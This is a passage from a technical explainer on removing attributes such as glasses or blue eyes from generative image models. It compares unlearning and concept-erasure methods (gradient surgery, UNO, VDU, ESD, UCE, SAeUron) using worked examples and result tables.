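Another option is to give the process a fixed end point. EraseDiff, proposed in *Erasing Undesirable Influence in Diffusion Models* (2024), trains the model to output unrelated random noise when given images from the forget set. In the celebrity experiment, this reduced the similarity score to 0.19 but raised FID to 117.8. The EraseDiff paper also reports that after the class tench, a kind of fish, was removed, images generated for it could still look somewhat like tench.

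### Gradient surgery and UNO

Gradient surgery tries to remove the part of a step that does the damage. The idea comes from multi-task learning, where training on a new task can undo an old one. Bae, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Surgery for One-shot Unlearning on Generative Model*, applied it to unlearning by subtracting from the forget gradient whatever part of it lies along the retain gradient g_r:

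ḡ_f = g_f − [(g_r · g_f) / (g_r · g_r)] g_r

The model then takes an ascent step along ḡ_f. Mandal and Gottwald reversed the roles. They subtract from the retain gradient whatever part lies along the forget gradient, and take an ordinary descent step along the remainder:

ḡ_r = g_r − [(g_r · g_f) / (g_f · g_f)] g_f

Suppose a model has only two weights, with g_r = (1, 0) and g_f = (0.8, 0.6). The product g_r · g_f is 0.8, so the two gradients point in similar directions. Surgery on the forget gradient subtracts 0.8 × (1, 0) and leaves (0, 0.6). Surgery on the retain gradient subtracts 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) and leaves (0.36, −0.48). The table shows, in multiples of the learning rate, how a very small step of each kind changes the weights and the two losses.

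| Step | Movement of the weights | Change in retain loss | Change in forget loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on the forget set | (0.8, 0.6) | +0.80 | +1.00 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | (−1, 0) | −1.00 | −0.80 |
| Surgery on the forget gradient, then ascent | (0, 0.6) | 0 | +0.36 |
| Surgery on the retain gradient, then descent | (−0.36, 0.48) | −0.36 | 0 |

Fine-tuning lowers the forget loss in this example because the model can still improve on both sets at once. In a perfectly trained model, the gradients for the two sets would point in opposite directions and cancel out.

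The version by Bae and colleagues raises the forget loss without changing the retain loss, but only for very small steps, because the gradients change as soon as the weights move. The forget loss also still has no upper limit. When Mandal and Gottwald tested this version on the digit 1 with a learning rate of 0.001, the model had lost the other digits by step 53. At a hundredth of that rate, it lasted for 530 steps, but the digits no longer looked much like the original model's.

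Their reversed version ran for 530 steps at both learning rates without collapsing. It is stable because it only takes descent steps on the retain set, but these steps don't directly raise the forget loss. Removal happens indirectly and slowly, as the model adapts to the retained images without refreshing what it learned from the others.

Mandal and Gottwald's main method, unlearning via orthogonalization (UNO), tries to make surgery unnecessary. It trains on the retain set with an added penalty:

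L_UNO = L_retain + β cos²ϑ, where cos ϑ = (g_r · g_f) / (‖g_r‖ ‖g_f‖)

The penalty is β cos² ϑ, where ϑ is the angle between the two gradients and β sets the penalty's strength. With β at zero, UNO is just fine-tuning. In the example, cos ϑ is 0.8, so the penalty is 0.64β. The penalty is zero when the gradients are at right angles, since cos ϑ is then zero, and a small step that helps the retain set leaves the forget loss unchanged. Squaring the cosine penalises gradients that point in opposite directions as much as gradients that point the same way.

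Reducing this penalty requires knowing how the gradients change as the weights move. For the face VAE, which has 8.7 million weights, a full table of these second derivatives would have about 76 trillion entries. UNO needs only the product of that table with certain vectors, which software can compute without building the table. A variant called UNO-S alternates UNO steps with surgery on the retain gradient.

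The penalty mainly affects the first few training steps. When Mandal and Gottwald replaced golden retrievers with Labradors, the cosine started at about 0.8, as in the example. After three steps, the penalty was about a hundredth of the retain loss, and the remaining steps mostly trained the model on the retained images.

L_UNO doesn't directly reward the model for producing fewer glasses, but Mandal and Gottwald also tested an optional term that does. A classifier estimates the share of generated images without the target, and the term penalises the model when that share falls short of nearly 100%. This made surgery far faster but did little to speed up UNO. A generator trained against a classifier may also learn to produce images that the classifier mislabels, in which case the same classifier can't reliably count how many images still contain the target.

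There is little evidence on how well UNO removes attributes such as glasses. Mandal and Gottwald used UNO-S to remove glasses, using the 13,193 CelebA photographs labelled as showing them. They published 18 before-and-after pairs but did not report how many images still showed glasses.

### Removing an attribute without a retain set

Variational Diffusion Unlearning (VDU), the method of Panda and colleagues, uses only the forget set and several saved copies of the model's weights. It starts from Bayes' rule:

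P(θ | D_r) ∝ P(θ | D_r, D_f) / P(D_f | θ)

D_r is the retain set and D_f the forget set. The left side describes the weights that training on the retain set alone would be likely to produce. The right side starts with the weights that the full training set makes likely, then marks them down according to how well they account for the forget set. The existing model supplies the first of these quantities and the forget images supply the second. In simplified form, the resulting loss is

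L_VDU = −(1 − γ) E_f + γ Σ (θ_i − μ_i)² / (2σ_i²)

E_f is the error in predicting the noise in forget images. The minus sign in the first term makes training increase this error, which is gradient ascent. The second term keeps each weight θ_i near its old value. In that term, μ_i and σ_i are the weight's average and spread across the saved copies of the model. The factor γ sets the balance between the two terms.

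Because VDU divides by the spread, it restricts changes to some weights far more than others. If a weight moves by 0.02 and its spread across the saved copies was 0.01, the move adds 2 to the sum. If its spread was 0.1, the same move adds only 0.02. The method assumes that a weight that varied a lot between copies can change without much harm.

Panda and colleagues acknowledge that VDU isn't mathematically guaranteed to work, because it minimises a lower bound on the quantity it is meant to reduce. Their experiments on whole classes also give only mixed support for the second term. When they removed ships from a model of small photographs, FID was 46 without the term and 24 with a little of it. When they removed the digit 1 or butcher shops, leaving the term out made almost no difference to FID. The learning rate of 0.000001 and stopping early, after one to four passes through the forget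 set, probably protect the model at least as much as the second term does. Five passes removed every digit 1 but raised FID from 14 to 219.

The test on CelebA attributes used a diffusion model that had an FID of 17.82 before removal. The table gives the percentage reduction in the number of generated images that a classifier labelled as having the attribute. FID here compares the generated faces with photographs that lack the attribute.

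| Method | Hats: reduction | FID | Glasses: reduction | FID | Fringes: reduction | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 84% | 11.73 | 87% | 10.36 | 86% | 12.75 |
| SalUn | 38% | 98.17 | 89% | 282.63 | 68% | 310.31 |
| ESD | 38% | 82.18 | 90% | 275.01 | 68% | 299.37 |
| VDU | 44% | 27.46 | 58% | 24.79 | 47% | 23.17 |

VDU keeps the faces recognisable, but the generator still produces the target attribute about half as often as before. A generator that showed glasses in 6.5% of its faces, the share in CelebA, would still show them in nearly 3% after VDU. The GAN methods described earlier removed at least 90% of fringes, hats and glasses in most of their tests, but those tests used different models and classifiers.

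The larger reductions for SalUn and ESD mean little, since an FID near 300 indicates images too badly damaged for a fair count. SalUn (2023) uses gradients to find the weights most relevant to the forget set and changes only those. ESD, a text-to-image method, trains a model to steer away from a prompt. Neither had a fair test here, because both normally also use retained images, and Panda and colleagues removed the steps that use them so that only fine-tuning had access to those images. SalUn also needs another class to steer towards, so Alberti and colleagues consider it unsuitable for unconditional models.

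The classifier is another weak point, because its reported accuracy on CelebA was only 81%. If it had been 81% accurate both on faces with glasses and on faces without them, most of its detections would have been false, and even a perfect removal would have appeared as a reduction of less than 18%. It must therefore have been much more than 81% accurate on faces without glasses. Its accuracy on each attribute is unknown, so small differences in the table, such as 38% against 44% for hats, are weak evidence.

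Fine-tuning did better than VDU on both measures because it trained on the whole retain set once. Its FID was even lower than the original model's, which suggests that the original training had stopped early and that some of the improvement came from more training. Panda and colleagues accept that fine-tuning is the best choice whenever retained images are available, and present VDU as a method for developers who don't have them.

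They also describe fine-tuning as the method that needs the least computation, but they measure computation in passes through the data, and the passes differ in length. If the experiment used all of CelebA, one pass of fine-tuning through the retain set for glasses covered 189,406 photographs, about seven times the 26,386 that VDU processed in two passes through the forget set.

VDU needs an estimate of the average and spread of each weight. For the digits and small photographs, Panda and colleagues trained four or five complete models to get it, which is more work than the single retraining VDU is meant to avoid. Saving several copies of the model during one training run worked almost as well. With four copies, the reduction for the digit 1 was 73% instead of 78%.

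A developer who can run the generator can probably also get retained images. Most faces from an unconditional model have no glasses, so the developer could collect thousands of such faces with a classifier or by hand, as Moon and colleagues did for GANs. Panda and colleagues ruled out generated images as well as original ones, which makes their comparison stricter than most real cases. Even a few retained images help. When Panda and colleagues followed VDU with one pass through 50 images per class, the reduction for the digit 1 rose from 72% to 89%, and FID fell from 14.33 to 7.46. They didn't repeat this test with attributes.

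### Training towards an edited image

Gradient ascent pushes a model away from the forget set without specifying what it should produce instead. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning the Unpromptable*, supply a replacement for each unwanted image. They edit the image to remove the unwanted feature, then train the diffusion model to produce this edited version, called a surrogate, whenever it would have produced the original.

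Applying the noising step described earlier t times to a clean image x_f gives the noisy image

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_f + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where ε is the combined noise and ᾱ_t is the product of the first t values of α. The correct prediction is normally ε. To redirect the model towards the surrogate x_s, Lee and colleagues change the correct prediction to

ε′ = (x_t − √ᾱ_t · x_s) / √(1 − ᾱ_t)

The new correct prediction, ε′, is the noise that would have turned the surrogate into the same noisy image. Suppose a forehead pixel is dark in the original (0.2) and skin-coloured in the surrogate (0.8). If ᾱ_t is 0.64 and ε is 0.5, the noisy pixel is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.46, so ε′ is (0.46 − 0.8 × 0.8) / 0.6 = −0.3. Once the model predicts −0.3, subtracting the noise gives skin instead of hair. For pixels that the edit left alone, ε′ equals ε, so the correct prediction there does not change. The loss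 is lowest when the prediction equals ε′, so training has an end point, unlike gradient ascent.

The method combines this loss with ordinary training on a retain set. It gives the forgetting loss more weight at steps with a lot of noise, where the model forms the overall shape of the picture, and almost none at steps with little noise, where it adds fine detail. This weighting may work better for removing a whole face than for changing eye colour, which affects only a few pixels. The method also uses gradient surgery when the two losses conflict.

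Lee and colleagues tested it on DDPM-CelebA, an unconditional diffusion model that generates faces at 256 × 256 pixels. The targets were photographs of individual people. A text-guided image-editing GAN produced each surrogate in under five seconds. The table shows the target's similarity score and the FID against real photographs. A target counts as forgotten if its similarity score is below 0.4.

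| Method | Similarity, one person | FID, one person | FID, four people in succession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with retain-set training | 0.18 | 226.1 | 410.8 |
| EraseDiff | 0.03 | 87.8 | 51.1 |
| SISS | 0.21 | 21.3 | 31.5 |
| Random retained faces as surrogates | 0.17 | 24.1 | 27.2 |
| Edited surrogates | 0.19 | 18.0 | 23.4 |

Edited surrogates gave the best FID in both tests. They also changed other faces less than SISS, which sometimes altered a person's hair or glasses. Editing the surrogates seems to matter more than the surgery. With mirror images as surrogates, the similarity score only just reached the 0.4 threshold, and other faces changed more. Leaving out surgery moved FID only from 14.70 to 14.72. The weakest edits left the similarity score at 0.43, above the threshold, while the strongest lowered it to 0.19 and raised FID by about 1.8.

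Lee and colleagues argue theoretically that replacing a training example can disturb a model less than deleting it. They prove this for ridge regression, a method of fitting a line to data, when only the example's output value changes. Their formula implies that replacement disturbs the line less only if the edit is smaller than the error the model would make on that example without having trained on it. That condition may fail for a common attribute such as a fringe, because a model trained on thousands of other fringes could probably predict another with little error.

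In principle, a developer could extend the method to an attribute such as a fringe by editing it out of several hundred faces and training on the pairs, much as Moon and colleagues train a GAN to imitate faces with shifted latent vectors. Lee and colleagues designed the method to change one image and leave similar ones alone, but removing an attribute must change every face that would show it, including faces unlike any of the examples. Training on many pairs with the same kind of edit might have that wider effect, though this is untested. The similarity score would also be the wrong measure, because a person without a fringe should still look like the same person.

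### When only images can specify the target

Example images are the natural way to specify what to remove from an unconditional diffusion model, and they don't have to come from its training set. Lee and colleagues removed faces taken from FFHQ, a dataset the model was not trained on, about as well as faces from its training data.

Removing an attribute from a text-to-image model requires example images when no wording separates the unwanted images from acceptable ones. For example, given the prompt "Ireland flag", Stable Diffusion 3 sometimes draws the flag correctly and sometimes incorrectly. Erasing the prompt would remove the correct flags too. Lee and colleagues painted corrections by hand and trained the model for 100 steps, with a retain set of 100 images generated from the same prompt. They did the same for the Japanese flag, and used an automatic editor for pictures of the Persian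 king Xerxes. In the published images, the errors disappear and acceptable versions remain, but Lee and colleagues report no counts or quality scores for Stable Diffusion 3, so we don't know how reliably the correction works.

Most hair and eye attributes have names, and "fringe", "beard" and "blue eyes" work as prompts. Example images would be more useful for removing a haircut that has no common name, or one shade of blue eyes while keeping the others. They would also help when a model adds glasses to people without being prompted to, because the prompt then contains no word to erase.

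## How is an attribute removed from a text-to-image model?

A developer can name the attribute to remove from a text-to-image model with a phrase such as "blue eyes". One kind of method pushes the output away from the phrase, and another maps the phrase to a different one. A third recalculates the weights that process the phrase, and a fourth switches off the internal features that respond to it. Researchers have tested all four mainly on objects, artistic styles and nudity. The main experiments in the papers that introduced these methods don't remove a hairstyle or an eye colour, so predictions about blue eyes have to be based on how each method works.

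### How a prompt steers the picture

Most of these studies use Stable Diffusion, which denoises a compressed version of the picture. Its text encoder produces roughly one vector per word of the prompt and passes information between the words, so the vector for "eyes" in "blue eyes" differs from the one in "brown eyes".

Cross-attention layers bring these vectors into the picture. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2024) explain in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* that two weight matrices turn each word vector c into a key k and a value v:

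k = W_k c  and  v = W_v c

Each position in the unfinished picture has a query, a vector that describes what has formed there so far. The better the query matches a word's key, the larger that word's share of attention. The position then receives an average of the words' values, weighted by these shares. For the prompt "a woman with blue eyes", the shares at a position where an eye is forming might be 0.1 for "woman", 0.3 for "blue" and 0.6 for "eyes", so the value of "blue" adds some blue there. The formula doesn't attach "blue" to "eyes", so a position on the woman's dress can also give "blue" a large share, and the dress then turns blue.

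Classifier-free guidance strengthens the effect of the prompt. At every step, the network predicts the noise once with the prompt and once without it, and the sampler combines the two:

ε_guided = ε(x_t) + α [ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t)]

Here x_t is the noisy picture, c now stands for the whole prompt, and α is the guidance scale, often 7.5. Suppose that at one point in the picture the network predicts 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with "blue eyes". The guided prediction is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45, so guidance multiplies the difference made by the prompt by 7.5.

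### Steering away from the phrase

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, used the same difference to remove a concept. Their method, ESD, trains the network to give a new prediction for the target prompt:

ε_new(x_t, c) = ε_old(x_t) − η [ε_old(x_t, c) − ε_old(x_t)]

The number η sets the strength of the removal. With the predictions above, the new prediction should be 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 for η = 1 and −0.7 for η = 3. Guidance then magnifies the change. If the prediction without a prompt stays at 0.2, the guided prediction for η = 1 becomes 0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.1 − 0.2) = −2.05, so the words "blue eyes" now push the picture away from blue eyes as strongly as they used to push it towards them.

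The formula follows from dividing each image's probability by the η-th power of the probability that the phrase fits it. Suppose the original model produces two portraits equally often, and "blue eyes" fits one with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. With η = 1, the second portrait becomes nine times as likely as the first, and with η = 3 it becomes 729 times as likely.

ESD needs no photographs. The network being trained generates partly denoised pictures from the target prompt, and a fixed copy of the original network supplies the two old predictions. Training takes 1,000 steps, with one picture per step. ESD also uses no retain set, so nothing in the loss directly protects other images.

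Comparing with an empty prompt is awkward for an attribute, because the difference between "blue eyes" and no prompt includes the colour, the eyes, the face around them and perhaps a close-up view. Reversing all of that could produce closed eyes, turned heads or pictures without people. A developer could use the prediction for "eyes" as the baseline instead, so that the difference is mostly the colour, but the published tests don't cover this.

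Those tests show that ESD can remove part of a concept and leave the rest. It sometimes removed only the crosses from churches or the ribs from parachutes. After ESD was used to remove churches, a classifier still recognised a church in 54.2% of the images that should have shown one, compared with 73.8% before. Partial removal is a failure when the target is an object, but it would help with an attribute if only the colour disappeared from "blue eyes".

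The result also depends on which weights ESD trains. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the image. ESD-u trains the other layers, which help to draw a concept whether or not the prompt names it. When Gandikota and colleagues removed Van Gogh's style, ESD-x barely changed other painters' styles, while ESD-u removed some of their similarities to Van Gogh. For blue eyes, ESD-x would mainly affect images whose prompts mention them. ESD-u should also change portraits whose prompts don't mention eyes, but with a greater risk of altering other eye colours.

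Across ten objects, ESD-u cut the share of images in which the classifier recognised the target object from 78.2% to 12.6%. The share for the other nine objects also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. A larger η removes more of the target but also affects other objects more. In a test on nudity, η = 1 removed 83% of nudity cases and lowered accuracy on ordinary objects by 7%, while η = 10 removed 92% and lowered accuracy by 34%.

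### Redirecting the phrase to an anchor

ESD doesn't specify what should replace the target. Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, let the developer choose an anchor, which is a phrase whose images replace those of the target. Training minimises the difference between two noise predictions:

L = ‖ε(x_t, anchor) − ε(x_t, target)‖

It treats the prediction for the anchor as fixed and changes only the one for the target.

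In one experiment, Kumari and colleagues trained a model to generate ordinary cats when prompted for Grumpy Cat, a cat famous from internet pictures. They used ChatGPT to write 200 prompts containing "cat" and generated 1,000 images from them with the model. They then replaced "cat" with "Grumpy Cat" in each prompt and trained the model to predict the same noise for the new prompts as for the old ones. A removal takes about five minutes.

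"Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat", so the training could also change what "cat" produces. To prevent this, Kumari and colleagues add ordinary training on the anchor prompts and their images. Removing "blue eyes" would need more protection, because the phrase shares one word with "green eyes" and the other with "blue dress". A developer would probably have to include both kinds of prompt in the ordinary training.

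The choice of anchor made little difference for Grumpy Cat. Both "British Shorthair cat" and "Felidae", the scientific name of the cat family, worked well. The choice would matter much more for eye colour. With "brown eyes" as the anchor, a model that had learned perfectly would generate brown eyes whenever a prompt requested blue ones. With "eyes" as the anchor, it would generate its usual mix of eye colours, including blue. If that mix matched the one among the Delaware students described earlier, 36% of the faces would still have blue eyes.

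Kumari and colleagues recommend an anchor that is broader than the target or similar to it. A broader anchor works for Grumpy Cat because a random cat is almost never Grumpy Cat. It works less well for blue eyes because a random pair of eyes is often blue. To get varied eye colours without blue, a developer could generate the anchor images from "brown eyes", "hazel eyes" and "green eyes" in chosen proportions, and in principle the model would learn to reproduce that mixture.

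### Recalculating the cross-attention weights

Unified Concept Editing (UCE), the method of Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, replaces training with a calculation that takes less than a minute. It looks for a new weight matrix W that minimises

Σ ‖W c − W_old c*‖² + Σ ‖W p − W_old p‖²

The first sum covers the phrases to remove. For each one, c is its vector and c* is the vector of a replacement, such as "brown eyes" for "blue eyes". The second sum covers the phrases to preserve, with vectors p. The best W has an exact formula:

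W = (Σ W_old c* cᵀ + Σ W_old p pᵀ) (Σ c cᵀ + Σ p pᵀ)⁻¹

UCE does this for the keys and again for the values.

A small example shows why attributes may be difficult for this method. Suppose each phrase has a vector of two numbers, one for "blue" and one for "eyes", and W turns the vector into an amount of blue. W's original weights are (1, 0). The developer wants "blue eyes" to give no blue, while "blue sky" and "eyes" stay unchanged.

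| Phrase | Vector | Blue before | Blue wanted | Blue after UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue eyes | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| blue sky | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| eyes | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | −0.33 |

No weights can meet all three goals, because the vector for "blue eyes" is the sum of the other two, which forces its output to be the sum of theirs. UCE gives (0.67, −0.33), which leaves some blue in the eyes and removes some from the sky.

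Real word vectors contain hundreds of numbers, and the encoder mixes the words of a phrase, so "blue eyes" is unlikely to be an exact sum. Suppose there is a third number that is nonzero only when the colour belongs to eyes. If "blue eyes" is (1, 1, 1), the weights (1, 0, −1) meet every goal. But if the third number is only 0.1, its weight has to be −10, and any other phrase with even a small value for that number changes a lot. For example, "grey eyes", with a third number of 0.05, would lose 0.5 units of blue. How well UCE works on an attribute therefore depends on how distinctly the text encoder represents the combination.

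UCE handles this conflict by adding the errors on targets and preserved phrases together, so a larger error on one can be offset by a smaller error on the other. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) modifies UCE to allow only changes that have no effect on the preserved vectors. In the two-number example, "blue sky" and "eyes" together use both numbers, so no such change exists and the blue eyes would remain. In the three-number example, the method finds the same weights as UCE.

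They also calculate the replacement from several safe phrases instead of requiring a single one. The developer lists the phrases, and the method takes the combination of their vectors closest to the target. For blue eyes, the list could be "brown eyes", "hazel eyes" and "green eyes". The result would be a blend of the three, which might give a mixed colour instead of one of the listed colours.

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on ten objects in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives the average share of target images in which a classifier still recognised the object, and the average loss of accuracy on the other nine objects.

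| Method | Target still recognised | Loss on other objects (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.9% | – |
| ESD | 7.2% | 19.5 |
| UCE | 7.8% | 6.7 |
| Double projections | 0.8% | 2.4 |

UCE did much worse on golf balls than it did on average. After UCE removed them, the classifier still recognised golf balls in 56% of images, compared with none after double projections. The new method should preserve the listed phrases exactly, yet it lost 2.4 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the text encoder, which adds information about each word's position and mixes information between words, so the vectors in a full prompt differ from those used in the calculation. This difference could matter more for attributes than for golf balls, because a colour word depends heavily on the words around it.

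### Switching off internal features

*SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) changes the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers while it generates a picture, and leaves its weights unchanged. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero, and then rebuild the vector from that list. The entries in the list are called features, and many respond to one recognisable thing, such as an ear or a paw.

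To find the features for a target, the method compares pictures that show it with pictures that don't:

score = (feature's share of all activation with the target) − (its share without the target)

A feature that accounts for 4% of the activation in pictures with blue eyes and 1% in other pictures scores 0.03. During generation, whenever one of the highest-scoring features rises above its usual level, the method multiplies it by a negative number. The autoencoder then turns the altered list of features back into activations.

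The choice of comparison pictures matters a great deal when removing an attribute. If half the pictures show blue-eyed people and the other half show streets and dogs, features for faces and eyes will score highly, and switching them off could spoil every face. Portraits of people with brown or green eyes would be a much better comparison. Small attributes are also harder to isolate because each activation vector describes a patch of the picture, and in a full-length portrait one patch may contain an iris, an eyelid and some skin.

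After SAeUron removed a target object in a 20-object benchmark, a classifier failed to recognise the target in 78.8% of images and still recognised 95.5% of the other objects. The figures for ESD were 92.2% and 55.8%, so SAeUron removed less but preserved more. Cywiński and Deja report that SAeUron does worse when a developer wants to keep concepts similar to the target, such as the other eye colours when removing one. SAeUron slows generation by only about 2%, but a user with a copy of the model can run the model without it.

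A concept often spreads over several features, so the developer has to search for the right group. In *SAEMNESIA*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025) trained the autoencoder with labels so that each concept has one feature of its own. The label comes from the prompt that produced the picture, and a loss trains the assigned feature to respond strongly when its concept is present. Another loss penalises correlation between object features and style features. The method reduced the search for suitable settings by 96.67%. For eye colour, a developer could penalise correlation between blue eyes and blond hair in the same way, if the training pictures include many brown-haired people with blue eyes.

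Changing such a feature might still be a poor way to remove the attribute. In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) found that features reliably detect and locate objects in the picture, but that changing the features often causes severe visual artefacts. The altered features produce activations unlike any that the later layers normally receive. The researchers got much cleaner removals by using the features only to detect the object, then replacing the activations there with ones that keep the usual statistics. If this also holds for eye colour, the feature should locate the irises, and the replacement activations should come from eyes of another colour.

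Other recent methods use features to guide changes to the weights. *PEAK* (2026) trains the model to suppress the target's features while limiting changes to other features. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) uses features to find the cross-attention block that represents the target most strongly, then trains only that block. Because these methods change the weights, a user can't undo the removal just by leaving out the autoencoder.

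### Separating the colour from the eyes

A method that removes the car from "a blue car next to a dog" has to remove the noun, and the car's colour should disappear with it. Removing blue eyes requires removing the colour while keeping the noun. In "a woman with blue eyes and a blue dress", the method must also remove only the "blue" that describes the eyes.

Dai, Zou and colleagues (2026) worked on the car version of this problem in *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery*. They started from Semantic Surgery, which subtracts the target's direction from the prompt's word vectors. This can remove the car and leave a blue dog, a fault known as attribute leakage. Their method, HGSS, pairs each colour word with its noun. During the first 60% of the denoising steps, it adjusts the word vectors so that each remaining colour word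 and its noun draw attention from the same parts of the picture.

HGSS removes coloured objects rather than their colours, but parts of the method could also be used to remove colours. It encodes the prompt again with the target blanked out and moves the original word vectors towards the result. If the prompt describes a woman with blue eyes and a blue dress, a developer could blank out only the "blue" that belongs to "eyes" and protect the pair "blue dress". The prompt would then leave the eye colour unspecified, so the model would still sometimes generate blue eyes.

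*CoreUnlearn*, by Zhao, Zhang and Yin (2026), takes the difference that a phrase makes to the network's prediction, as ESD does, and trains a small network to split it into four components. The components differ in whether they change with the starting noise and whether they change when the developer slightly disturbs the phrase's vector, so they aren't visual parts such as "blue" and "eyes". To teach the small network this division, Zhao and colleagues swap components between the original and disturbed versions and check that the right prediction results.

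Zhao and colleagues then remove the component that stays the same from picture to picture but changes with the text. In "blue eyes", this probably includes both the colour and the eyes, since both appear in nearly every picture and depend on the words. Disturbing the vector at random gives the method no basis for separating them. Disturbing only the colour, by changing "blue" to "brown" or "green", might separate them, but the paper doesn't test this.

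The results on objects suggest that a smaller intervention causes less damage. CoreUnlearn reduced recognition of the target from 90.5% to 9.4% and kept 87.8% accuracy on other objects. Under the same conditions, UCE reduced recognition further, to 1.9%, but kept only 76.8% accuracy on other objects.

### Other ways of asking for blue eyes

A prompt may produce blue eyes without using that phrase, for example by asking for "azure eyes" or "eyes the colour of cornflowers", or by naming a famous blue-eyed actor. UCE is particularly vulnerable to such prompts because, for a phrase of several words, it edits the vector of the last word, which is "eyes" in "blue eyes" but "blue" in "eyes of the palest blue".

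After Kumari and colleagues removed Van Gogh's style, the prompt "starry night painting" still produced his picture. They could fix this by also removing that phrase, but only once they knew about it. When the researchers changed only the text embedding, the table of vectors from which the text encoder starts, misspellings such as "Van Gough" also brought the style back. Changing the cross-attention weights was more robust to those misspellings.

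Dai and colleagues report how often a target still appears when the prompt uses a related word, such as "poodle" after the removal of mammals. The target appeared in about 92% of cases with the unedited model and 84% with either ESD or UCE, so those removals barely affected related words. Semantic Surgery reduced the figure to 30% and HGSS to 10%. Most of the improvement came from looking up words in WordNet, a database that records that a poodle is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of mammal. A similar lookup could connect "azure" with "blue", but it would probably miss the actor.

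Alternatively, a developer could remove a long list of phrases at once. When UCE removed 100 artists together, FID on general prompts rose only from 14.49 to 15.09, but with 500 artists it reached 72.40. Removing several dozen ways to say "blue eyes" might therefore be feasible, although these phrases overlap with "green eyes" and "blue sky" more than artists' names overlap with each other.

### Blue eyes that nobody requested

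Many generated portraits have blue eyes even though the prompt doesn't mention eyes. For example, the prompt "a Swedish violinist" doesn't specify an eye colour, so a method that changes only how the model responds to "blue eyes" may have no effect on the result.

Tests on nudity provide the closest evidence, because many of their 4,703 prompts don't mention nudity. Cywiński and Deja report how many exposed body parts a detector found in the resulting images.

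| Method | Detections |
|---|---|
| Original model | 743 |
| Concept ablation | 838 |
| ESD-x | 315 |
| UCE | 182 |
| ESD-u | 123 |
| SAeUron | 18 |

Concept ablation, which trains on prompts that name the target, did not reduce the number of detections. ESD-u left far fewer detections than ESD-x, as expected from a method that changes the layers outside cross-attention. UCE did better than ESD-x even though both change cross-attention, perhaps because its edit also affects words with similar vectors. Counts vary between studies (for ESD-u, Dai and colleagues list 55 detections instead of 123), so small differences in the table mean little.

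SAeUron has an advantage here because its features respond to what is forming in the picture. Cywiński and Deja could identify objects from the features even when they used only the half of the calculation that doesn't receive the prompt. If the autoencoder has learned a feature for blue eyes, that feature should therefore respond to the violinist too.

UCE can also change what a model produces by default. It extends the earlier method TIME, which edits assumptions such as the red colour of roses. To adjust the mix of genders and races among doctors, UCE adds a multiple of each attribute's vector to the vector for "doctor". It generates images, measures the share with each attribute, adjusts the multiples and repeats until every share is within five percentage points of its goal. Given a classifier for eye colour, the same procedure could lower the share of blue eyes for "violinist". Even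 with a goal of zero, though, that tolerance would allow blue eyes in almost 5% of the portraits, and the developer would have to repeat the procedure for every other word that can produce a face.

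## Why do other features change too?

Removing one attribute often changes others, because a model learns from images in which attributes occur together. Researchers call this link between attributes inside a model entanglement. The evidence for it in GANs and VAEs comes from facial attributes such as glasses, but in text-to-image models it comes almost entirely from tests on objects, artistic styles and nudity.

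### How age gets mixed up with glasses

Suppose a generator produces 1,000 faces with these invented counts:

| | Old | Young | Total | Share old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With glasses | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80% |
| Without glasses | 180 | 720 | 900 | 20% |

Suppose also that the latent vector has only two numbers, one for glasses (1 with, 0 without) and one for age (1 old, 0 young). The average face with glasses is then (1, 0.8), and the average face without them is (0, 0.2). The difference, (1, 0.6), is the latent direction for glasses, and it includes a large change in age.

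Subtracting this direction from an old person with glasses, (1, 1), gives (0, 0.4), so the glasses disappear and the person also looks much younger. A young person with glasses, (1, 0), becomes (0, −0.6), which is younger than any face in the table.

The direction can also pick out the wrong faces. The product z · z_e from the earlier formula is 1.48 for the average face with glasses and 0.12 for the average face without, so the midway threshold is 0.8. A very old person without glasses, say at (0, 1.5), scores 0.9, so a method using this threshold would treat that face as wearing glasses and make it younger.

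Small samples add entanglement by chance. If half of all people face left, the share facing left among 20 marked images will typically differ from 50% by about 11 percentage points, and the direction will then also turn heads slightly.

### What people noticed when glasses disappeared

Moon and colleagues tested for such changes with 13 participants from a graduate school for machine learning and artificial intelligence. Each participant looked through 500 generated faces and marked the ones with glasses, which took about five minutes. The researchers then used each participant's marks to alter a separate copy of StyleGAN and asked that participant to judge the result in three ways.

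Participants first looked for glasses in 500 new images, each chosen at random from the original or the altered model. On average, they found 47.9 faces with glasses from the original model and 3.2 from the altered one. If these are counts and each model supplied about half the images, glasses fell from 19% of faces to 1.3%. In the main experiments, the classifier detected glasses in only 6.16% of the original StyleGAN's faces, so it probably missed many that people could see.

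Participants then compared the quality of 50 pairs of images. They preferred each model in about 15 pairs and judged the other 20 or so to be similar.

The last task tested for side effects. Participants saw ten pairs of faces and reported how many features other than glasses had changed. The two models generated the faces in each pair from the same latent vector. On average, participants saw no other change in 45% of comparisons, one or two changed features in 43%, and more than two in 12%. Answers varied widely between participants, perhaps because each judged a different altered model.

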